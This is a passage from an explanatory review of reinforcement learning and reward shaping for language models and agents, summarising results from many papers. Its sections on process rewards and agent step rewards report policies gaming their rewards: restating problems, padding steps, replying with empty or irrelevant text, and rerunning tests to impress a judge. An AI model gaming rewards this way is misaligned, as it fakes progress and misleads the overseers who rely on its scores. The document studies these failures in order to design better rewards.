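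Supervised training on expert solutions to the same 200 questions gained three bridge questions and lost seven. It also cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 46. Distillation from R1 expanded the range of questions a model could solve, but training on someone else's solutions doesn't always do this, because a narrow set of demonstrations can replace useful variety that the model already had.

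### Putting known skills together

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model is combining skills or recalling solutions, because pretraining may have included similar problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem with 25 invented functions that change strings of letters. One puts brackets around each letter, and another removes repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess from the names what they did.

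Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, through supervised training on the model's own correct solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct outputs for nested functions such as func_16(func_15(x)), without showing the model the definitions. They divided the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group and tested on combinations from the other.

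| Test problems | Practice on single functions | Practice on pairs of functions |
|---|---|---|
| Three nested functions | near zero | from 5% to about 30% |
| Four nested functions | near zero | from 1% to 15% |

Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model had needed only that skill, it would have solved about 73% of the three-function problems. It solved fewer, so it evidently couldn't combine functions reliably. Practice on pairs taught some of that ability, which carried over to functions outside the practice set and to longer combinations. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, provided the model had already learned the basic skills for that puzzle. Supervised training on correct solutions to the same pairs improved performance on longer combinations only a little.

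This is convincing evidence of combining. The evidence for creating is less direct, because starting accuracies of 5% and 1% are low but not negligible. However, Yuan and colleagues report large gains in pass@k on combinations where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, and little change on easier ones. They suggest that averaging over easy and hard problems hid similar gains in earlier studies. On MATH-500, for instance, Yue and colleagues' starting model already had a pass@256 of 96.2%, so it had little room to improve.

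A later experiment found that reinforcement learning could not teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve several arithmetic subproblems in a row, carrying each result forward. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if earlier supervised training had included some two-part problems. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the easiest combinations, which their model sometimes got right. A model that starts with three parts and has never practised combining may produce no successes to reinforce. Qu's models needed a little supervised practice at combining for the same reason.

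### Shortcuts that the starting model almost never finds

The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They used an invented grammar in which they could check every step. Each rule lets a model replace a group of letters with a single letter, such as *dff* with *b*. They first trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of steps, each applying one rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to a target letter, with a reward of 1 if the steps linked up and ended at the target.

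Each answer could contain at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time was too long, so the model needed valid shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, the model can turn *bae* directly into *a*. The model had not seen such combined steps in pretraining.

In 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest of five levels, one of 16 at the third and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on the first three levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts. Its early successes used mostly single-rule steps. Combined steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most combined steps were shortcuts that the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.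 This is the pattern premise 3 predicts, in which training turns occasional discoveries into habits and then builds on them.

Supervised training on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. It also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. The difference comes from how the two methods use failures. Suppose that n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and that a particular step appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. GRPO's push on that step is proportional to

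$$\frac{a}{n} - \frac{b}{G-n}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and four failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 1/2 − 4/6, which is negative. GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely, whereas supervised training copies it from the successful attempt. Akgül and colleagues found a similar benefit from failures. Without failed attempts, ReasonMaxxer raised a small model's MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, compared with 50.2% for the full method.

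The starting model still mattered. When pretraining contained the usual number of reducing steps but fewer of them in a row, reinforcement learning did not develop the shortcuts as well. The model needed some experience of applying the rules one after another, in addition to knowing each rule.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After supervised training to remove one element at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved within 16 attempts 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used one shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

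In both experiments, the length limit made the problems hard. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved some of them using single steps, so part of what training added may have been a shorter procedure for something they could already do. But within the stated limits on length and attempts, training created new procedures as well as combining existing ones, and the checks on each step rule out lucky guesses. We don't yet know how often this happens in ordinary training on mathematics or code, where nobody can list all the valid steps in advance.

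### What mathematical discoveries can show

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they did more than repeat known answers. But these solutions may still have been within the starting model's reach. A system that makes a very large number of attempts and checks each one can find a proof that a single attempt would almost never produce, even if reinforcement learning did not make that proof more likely.

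To credit a discovery to reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the starting model the same tools, checker and number of attempts, and see whether it fails. Yue and colleagues could make such comparisons because both the starting and trained versions of their models were public. Without one, a discovery is strong evidence of what the whole system can do, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with pretraining and search.

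## What added rewards can and cannot do

When success is too rare to learn from, developers can also pay a policy for making progress. A robot arm that earns 1 for opening a drawer might earn a little for touching the handle. *Reward shaping* means adding designed rewards to the true reward in order to make learning faster. If R is the true reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the learner trains on

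$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s')$$

where F is the shaping reward. The true reward remains the objective, which separates shaping from changing the goal. A developer who still judges the arm by open drawers is shaping, while one who would settle for a touched handle has changed the task. Easier tasks leave the reward rule alone and change the situations in which the policy practises. An exploration bonus, such as Song and colleagues' count of past answers, depends on what the learner has already tried, so it fades with repetition. A shaping reward normally expresses an opinion about which states or actions are good.

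### A bonus that cancels out

A policy that is best for R′ may be a poor one for R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. They give each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and reward changes in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a rollout from s₀ to s_T, the shaping rewards add up to

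$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the final state has zero potential, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which the policy can't influence because it doesn't choose the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's average return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Summing from a later state s gives −Φ(s), so shaping lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s) and leaves the advantages unchanged.

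*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates the conditions for language-model agents. The shaping must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential after the last turn must be zero. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If a time limit ends the rollout and the last potential stays in the total, the policy is rewarded for being near the goal when time runs out, even if it never arrives.

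Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form makes the wrong policy look best in some task. With γ = 1, if F is not a difference of potentials, some state has two routes to the end with different shaping totals. Suppose the totals differ by 2, and the route with the lower total is truly better by 1. The worse route then has the higher total reward once shaping is added. But the converse only guarantees that such a task exists. Someone who knows how a particular task works may know that a given bonus is harmless there.

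### Position as the potential

A lecture example in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) has four states in a row, with a goal to the right of the last one. Each move between states costs 1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. One way to encourage the learner is to add 3 for every move right between states. The alternative is to give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well, so that a move right adds 3 and a move left takes 3 away. Here are the returns, with γ = 1, if the learner first shuttles between the two leftmost states:

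| Behaviour | True return | With 3 for each move right | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 trips right and back, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 trips right and back, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Under the simple bonus, each pointless trip raises the score by 1. The potentials add 9 to every row, which is the goal's potential minus the starting state's. (The goal's potential isn't zero here, but this does no harm because every finished rollout ends there.)

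The ideal potential is the *optimal value function*, the best average return obtainable from each state. It is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four states, and 0 at the goal. Every move right, including the last, then has a shaped reward of 0, and every move left has −2. The learner could choose perfectly by comparing immediate rewards, without looking ahead, but anyone who can write down these values has already solved the task.

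In practice, designers approximate the potential. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world in which the learner moved in its intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that as the potential. In a second version, the learner had to collect four flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Both potentials sped up learning, even though they were rough estimates.

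*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's current value estimates as the potential, so no one has to design it. This can spread information the learner already has. But if the estimates all start at zero, both they and the shaping rewards stay at zero until the learner receives a reward from the task.

### Shaping as prior knowledge

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what kind of help a potential provides. The proof concerns Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After every step, the learner corrects the estimate in proportion to an error:

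$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as a change to its initial estimates. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, and a second receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates in each state s. The second learner's error contains an extra γΦ(s′) from the next state and an extra −Φ(s) from the present one, which add up to the shaping reward that the first learner receives. Given the same experience, both therefore make the same corrections at every step. They also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates within a state, which is true of nearly all common rules.

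Added rewards based on good guesses can greatly speed up exploration. Suppose a Q-learner on Kakade and Langford's 50-state chain starts with estimates of zero, picks the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. Its estimates all stay at zero until it reaches the reward, so it takes as long as the random policy, about 3.4 × 10^15 steps on average. With position as the potential, a move right immediately scores better than a move left, so the learner advances one state every three steps and crosses the chain in 147 steps on average.

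A potential that falls towards the goal would also satisfy the theorem. The best policy would still be to go right, but this learner would almost certainly drift back to the left end and stay there permanently. Ng and colleagues guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but they don't limit how long a learner takes to find it. Wiewiora also warns that initial estimates that are too low can make the time to a first success exponential, while optimistic estimates keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

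Language models raise a further difficulty, because GRPO stores no value estimates and judges a rollout by its full return. With a final potential of zero, shaping changes the return from time t to

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the policy takes at time t, so subtracting it, like subtracting the average, leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. If every rollout on a prompt fails, they all get the same shaped total, and there is still no reward variance to learn from. PPO can benefit, because its value network may judge an action from a few steps ahead instead of waiting for the full return. When training uses full returns, an added reward can give direction at the zero-reward barrier only if it violates the theorem's conditions, and then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

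### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) contains the standard example of how an added reward can go wrong. The learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

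About half of each circle leads towards a distant goal. If the bonus were proportional to the distance gained, every lap would be rewarded for 40 to 100 metres of progress, with no penalty for the way back. If the negative of the distance to the goal were used as a potential, the penalty on the second half of the lap would exactly cancel the bonus from the first.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recreated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Performance got worse during training because the learner got better at collecting the bonus instead of heading for the goal. They then turned the same bonus into a potential. A second value estimate, trained alongside the main one, learns to predict the negative of the bonus, and the changes in this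 estimate from one step to the next serve as the shaping reward. Once the estimate has settled, these changes match the original bonus on average. With this version, the learner found the goal much sooner than it did without any added reward.

The unconverted bonus did far less damage on a different task, balancing a pole on a cart, because going round in loops to collect it was compatible with the objective of keeping the pole up for as long as possible. The converse theorem does not account for this kind of knowledge about a task.

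### Measuring progress through a proof or calculation

Process rewards are the modern form of shaping for language models. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem shows how much they could help if a checker judged every step perfectly. Real systems mostly use a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a solution. Developers train it on human labels or on estimates of how often a partial solution leads to a correct answer. When Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Rewarding Progress* what such a model should measure, models trained without human labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

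Setlur and colleagues reward each step for progress, the change in the chance of success. A separate policy, the prover, completes the solution many times from just before the step and from just after it, and the reward is the difference between the two success rates. Suppose the step is a plan to subtract the overlap in the counting problem, and it raises the prover's success rate from 30% to 70%. The reward is 0.4, even if the model then miscounts and answers wrongly. Training adds a multiple of this reward to the ordinary outcome signal. A network trained to predict the change replaces the prover during training.

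The change has the form of a potential difference, with the prover's success rate as the potential. Summed over a whole rollout, the changes would equal the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success. But the method credits each step only with its own change, not with later changes, so it can reward a good step in a failed attempt. For the same reason, Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

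The choice of prover matters a lot. If the prover is the model itself, the added term only repeats, on average, what the outcome signal already contains. Setlur and colleagues often used a *best-of-K* prover, which makes K attempts with the original model and keeps the best, so its success rate is the original model's pass@K. The table shows how much this prover's scores differ between a good step and a poor one.

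| Model's success rate after the good and the poor step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.0008 |
| 4% and 2% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prover that is too strong succeeds after either step, so its results don't distinguish them. A weak one often fails after both. In the last row, as on Prakash and Buvanesh's star graphs, there are no successes to compare, however large K is. Like a potential, the measure depends on a person or model already knowing something about what leads to success.

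Progress rewards produced large gains when some completions succeeded. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Progress rewards raised test accuracy by 11% and 15%, at least 7% more than training with a learned outcome reward, and reached the outcome-trained model's accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. With step-by-step search, the resulting model also solved many problems that an earlier version had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so a useful prover doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained.

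The method depends on restarting many times from each partial solution, which rules it out for physical robots, as *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out.

*SHAPE* (2026) stays closer to the original theory and rewards each segment of a solution for raising an estimated potential. It reports better accuracy on several benchmarks with considerably shorter answers. However, its discount factor varies with length, which breaks the matching-discount condition. The added reward can therefore change which answers count as best, and it seems intended to favour short ones.

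### Collecting points without solving the problem

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate. The model learned to open every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can solve a restated problem just as easily as the original, so the restatement earned a high reward without making progress. In one example, the model then set up the correct formula for choosing 4 people out of 25 but gave the answer as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

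The same problem as the bicycle's lap appears whenever training adds up step scores. Four good steps at 0.9 each earn 3.6, and adding six restatements at 0.9 each raises the total to 9.0. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found models repeating needless steps for this reason. One of its remedies rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so the total stays bounded however long the answer gets.

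Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. It scored at or near the top of the published tests for finding errors, but when they trained a language model on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the language model's average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The reward model had scored steps that only planned the work higher than steps that did it, so the language model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

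They then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that an answer is worth only as much as its worst remaining step and padding adds no reward. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps that outcome rewards needed. Around step 270, the model began to exploit another weakness by replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it couldn't detect that no solution would follow and didn't penalize these replies.

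Adding true answers for a tenth of the problems largely prevented this, and gave the best average, 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for outcome rewards alone. Most of that lead comes from AMC 2023, a test of only 40 problems. Without it, the three averages lie between 45.3% and 46.0%. Stability is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to mix in true answers, but training can still collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a similar run, it collapsed within five updates of the answer checker first accepting long, repetitive answers.

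In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME problems, using two public process reward models instead of the true answers.

| Reward model | Reward by the end | True accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak | elaborate but faulty reasoning |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0% | one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

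The Qwen model scores an answer by its lowest-scoring step, but a policy can still exploit this with a single empty sentence, which contains no mistake. To find out what the other policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. Given the policy's accuracy, the other 57% didn't come from sound reasoning either. AIME is far too hard for a model of this size, which left it few ways to raise its reward by reasoning better, and the same reward models might do less harm on easier problems. But *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) also found that the step score rose while accuracy on MATH fell, in models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token.

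Agents that use tools can do the same with actions. If filling in a form field earns a point, an agent on a website can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding such steps only when the agent also reaches the real goal. This prevents the exploit, but an agent that never reaches the goal then gets no reward, which is the problem step rewards were meant to solve.

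*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that could rerun the same test command several times to convince a judge that it was fixing and retrying. To discourage such habits, the paper uses step scores of only 0 or −1. An agent can't accumulate points from these scores, though it may avoid penalties by doing less.

Scoring the state of the work is more promising than scoring the agent's activity. *Tev* (2026) breaks a long office-style task into results that a program can check in the agent's files, and uses their weighted sum as a potential. The potential falls if the agent destroys finished work, so doing and undoing work earns no net reward. *Tev* also requires that untouched files and a set of attempted exploits score 0, and that the score reaches 1 exactly when the final checker accepts the result.

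*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared rewards of this kind with ones based on surface appearance or a language model's judgement. The reward based on verified state predicted final success substantially better, and far fewer rollouts scored high on apparent progress but failed. But the rollouts came from partly trained policies, and both Cheng and colleagues' reward model and the bonus in the bicycle example seemed sensible until a policy had trained on them for long enough.

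## How much reward shaping is needed when the environment gives the feedback

Developers design step rewards because a pass or fail at the end of a rollout carries little information, but many environments already return more. When a program crashes, the learner can see the error message, the line number and the input that caused the crash, and developers don't have to assign points to any of them.

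*Environment feedback* is everything the environment returns to the learner, including reward, observations, error messages and test results. The reward enters the policy-gradient update as a number, and the other feedback can reduce the need for shaping in three ways. The policy can use it to correct mistakes before the rollout ends, training can use it to learn from failed rollouts, and a graded score can replace a pass or fail. Someone still has to design the environment and write good tests, but a test describes the task rather than how to do it.

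### Correcting mistakes within a rollout

Suppose a task has ten steps, the policy gets each one right 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 only if all ten are right. A rollout then succeeds with probability 0.2^10, or about once in ten million. Now suppose the reward stays the same, but an error message appears after every failed step and the policy may try again. With three tries, it gets through a step with probability 1 − 0.8^3, which is 48.8%, and through all ten with probability 0.488^10, which is about 0.08%, or some 7,500 times higher than before.

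| Tries per step | Chance of passing a step | Chance of full success | Rollouts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% | 9.8 million |
| 2 | 36% | 0.004% | 27,000 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.08% | 1,300 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.9% | 53 |
| 10 | 89% | 32% | 3 |

The extra tries alone can't explain the improvement. Three complete rollouts without error messages also allow up to 30 step attempts, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 1 in 3.3 million. The error message helps because it arrives before the policy builds more steps on the mistake. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's process rewards also replaced one long search with a series of short ones, but here the information arrives as an observation instead of a reward.

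With three tries per step, a training run of 100,000 rollouts would contain about 77 successes for outcome rewards to reinforce, whereas without retries it would have a 1% chance of containing even one. This benefit from retries is consistent with premise 4, because the policy still has to produce every correct step itself. It also explains why PASS@(k,T), Zhai and colleagues' measure for search agents, limits the rounds of interaction as well as the number of attempts.

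The size of the benefit depends on how the policy uses the message. If reading it raises the chance of success on each retry from 20% to 50%, the whole task succeeds 11% of the time. If the policy mostly repeats its mistake and each retry works only 5% of the time, the task succeeds once in 360,000 rollouts. Mistakes that produce no message also lower the success rate. If two of the ten steps can fail silently and the policy gets three tries at each of the other eight, with a 20% chance each, it succeeds about once in 7,800 rollouts. The calculation assumes that a failed step does no damage, which is reasonable for a program that won't compile but not for a robot that has dropped a glass.

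### Relabelling a failure with the goal it reached

A rollout that fails despite these corrections may still be useful for training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for learning from failed rollouts, intended to avoid complicated reward engineering for robot arms. The arm had to push an object, slide it, or pick it up and place it, and was rewarded only for completing the task.

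*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), which uses the same method, sets out the steps. The policy receives a goal g as part of its input. The reward r(s, g) is −1 at every step where the state s doesn't satisfy the goal, so a failed rollout earns −1 throughout and gives no direction for improvement. A function m then finds a goal that the final state does satisfy, and training recalculates every reward as if that had been the goal all along:

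$$g' = m(s_T), \qquad r'_t = r(s_t, g')$$

Suppose a robot arm is meant to push a block 30 cm but pushes it only 10 cm. The rollout failed at the task, but it becomes a successful example if its goal is relabelled as 10 cm. Because the same network handles every distance, learning to push 10 cm can help it push 30 cm. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the result as an implicit curriculum. The relabelled goals are at first ones that random behaviour can reach, and they get closer to the intended goals as the policy improves.

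Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method with parts removed and found that relabelling was crucial to making training possible on these tasks. Policies trained in simulation also worked on a physical robot.

Relabelling works only under narrow conditions. The policy was aiming at a different goal when it acted, so the learning algorithm has to be able to learn from off-policy data. The arm also has to touch the block sometimes, because otherwise every relabelled goal is to leave the block where it is, and the policy learns nothing about pushing. Finally, the end state has to be a goal someone might want, as a block's position is. A program that fails its tests rarely solves some other useful problem.

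### Learning from an explanation of the failure

Language models can learn from such a program if the environment returns text about what went wrong. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer after reading it. Training then makes the model more likely to give the second answer when it sees only the question, so it no longer needs the critique after training. *Beacon* did something similar with hints from a stronger model, but in the 2026 paper the model finds the correction itself from the critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) trains on the first answers and the revisions together. Across eight reasoning tasks, it consistently outperformed reinforcement learning that used only numerical feedback.

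Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second answer. They show the model its question again together with the feedback, and recalculate how likely it now finds each token of its original answer. The model with the feedback in view acts as a *self-teacher* for the model without it. If x is the question, f the feedback and y_{<t} the answer so far, the advantage of a possible next token v is

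$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a range ending at n + 1, which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, and that these become 20% and 80% once the feedback is added to its context. The "+ 1" then has an advantage of −1.5 and the bracket +2.1, while tokens unaffected by the feedback have advantages near zero. GRPO would give every token of the answer the same advantage.

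The update covers the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can strengthen the closing bracket even though the model never sampled it there. This goes beyond premise 1, under which an update strengthens only sampled behaviour and whatever shares parameters with it. The update is still limited, because the positions all come from the model's own attempts and the model has to be able to work out the correction from the feedback.

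Hübotter and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages like those on programming practice sites. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and reached GRPO's final level with a quarter as many generations. In a separate comparison over 60 training steps, they varied what the self-teacher saw:

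| Feedback shown to the self-teacher | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Environment output, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the model itself, if there was one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

Error messages alone did about as well as GRPO, so much of the gain over GRPO depended on combining them with successes from the same group. Some of the gain also came from finer credit for individual tokens. But the method still beat GRPO with the advantages averaged into one number per answer, so the text itself was useful. The final evaluation appears to use the same problems as training, with half of the tests held back, so the scores measure how well the model learned a given set of problems more than how well it programs in general.

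The strongest evidence that text feedback can replace a first success comes from problems the model almost never solved. On nine of them, a set of 64 attempts contained a success less than 3% of the time, which implies fewer than about one success per 2,000 attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time and measured how often it found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

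| Method | Nine very hard problems | 19 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| One long conversation with feedback | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| Training on the feedback | 53.2% | 78% |

Training on the feedback solved one problem that neither other method did. It first succeeded on that problem at attempt 321, after 20 updates of 16 attempts each. All of those attempts had failed, so GRPO would have learned nothing from them. Showing the model the feedback once was not enough either, because the self-teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most of these problems. The improvement came from many small, successive corrections. However, the test covered only nine problems, and the researchers included only those that at least one of the methods had solved.

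The method needs a model that can interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Uninformative or misleading messages would also give it little to learn from. The self-teacher also needs to change more slowly than the model it teaches. When it changed just as fast, training eventually diverged, and accuracy peaked at 36.1% instead of about 50%.

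*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) goes further and uses no reward. The agent starts from human demonstrations, tries actions of its own and learns from the states they lead to. For example, an agent that submits a form with an empty field can learn that this brings up an error page. The resulting states show what an action does but not always whether it was a good choice, which is presumably why the method still relies on demonstrations.

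### Graded scores on open problems

Some environments can measure how good a result is, such as how fast a program performs a calculation or how tight a bound a mathematical construction proves. Almost any two valid attempts then get different rewards, so the rollouts in a group rarely all score the same. This score isn't reward shaping, because it is the true objective.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used such scores for *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the problem it has to solve. For each problem, gpt-oss-120b made 25,600 attempts over 50 training steps of 512 rollouts. Each run cost about $500. The reward was the score or its inverse, such as one divided by the running time, and invalid solutions earned zero.

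Ordinary training maximises the average score, but someone looking for a record needs only one excellent solution. Suppose the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds. In a group of 64 attempts, 32 take 5,000 microseconds, 31 take 2,000 and one takes 1,900. If the reward is 2,000 divided by the running time, the fastest program gets 1.05 and those that match the record get 1. Their advantages over the group average are +0.35 and +0.30, so training reinforces breaking the record only slightly more than matching it.

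Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the objective instead of redesigning the reward. They weight each attempt by an exponential of its reward R:

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathrm{mean}(e^{\beta R})}, \qquad A = w - 1$$

Here β sets how strongly the best attempts stand out, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model is left out. With β at 50, the record-breaker's advantage in the same example is about +19, compared with +0.4 for programs that match the record and −1 for the slow ones. The right value of β changes during training, so the method adjusts it automatically. It also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and starts new attempts from promising ones, much as Go-Explore returns to archived states.

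The parts of the method were tested separately on a task from a competition to write fast code for graphics processors. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Starting point of each attempt | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Exponential weights | From scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Archived solutions | 2,061 |
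| Average reward | Archived solutions | 1,986 |
| Exponential weights | Archived solutions | 1,203 |

Without the archive, training on a finely graded score was hardly better than repeated sampling. Adding the archive let even a model that didn't learn find a program that ran more than twice as fast, and the exponential weights then improved the result beyond the human record. The graded score made small improvements visible, but the search also had to build on them. Each row gives the best result of one run, so small differences mean little.

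The method set new records on most of the problems. It lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about dividing whole numbers into two sets, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also improved a bound for one autocorrelation inequality, and its programs would have won two past programming contests. On a second autocorrelation inequality it fell short of the record of 0.961, reaching 0.959, and on one graphics-processor task it did no better than the best human entry. Training was not always necessary for a record, since 25,600 independent attempts without it lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380906.

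Designers still have to choose how to turn a graded score into a reward. *CURIO* (2026), a later method tested on seven similar problems, uses the raw score as the reward for three of them, its inverse for another three, and the cube of a rescaled score for the last. The best solution stays the same as long as better scores always give higher rewards, but the conversion changes how strongly training responds to an improvement. For example, inverting the first autocorrelation bound makes the reward for the new record 0.003 higher than the reward for the best human result.

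The choice of what to measure matters more than the amount of reward shaping. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used their method to find an algorithm that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The algorithm clearly beat existing ones on the benchmark, but the biologist they asked to review it warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insight. A graded score also doesn't guarantee a path to the best solution, since every intermediate version may score worse than the current one. And their method doesn't yet work when the environment returns only pass or fail, which is where learning from text is most useful.

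### How much reward design real systems used

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, provides a rare direct comparison between shaped and unshaped rewards. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in games that can last tens of thousands of time steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 reward terms. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, and collecting 1,000 gold was also worth 6. Three other rules made one team's gain the other's loss, reduced every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, and shared rewards among teammates. The designers based these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't apply to them.

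Some of this design may have been unnecessary. When the five players kept moving as one group, the designers added a penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map, but a later test showed little benefit from it.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. To their surprise, the system learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. A difference of about 8 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. The win-only system needed far more games than the shaped version. It played the opening less well and had mainly learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, shortly before the result. The run was too small to show how good a win-only system could become.

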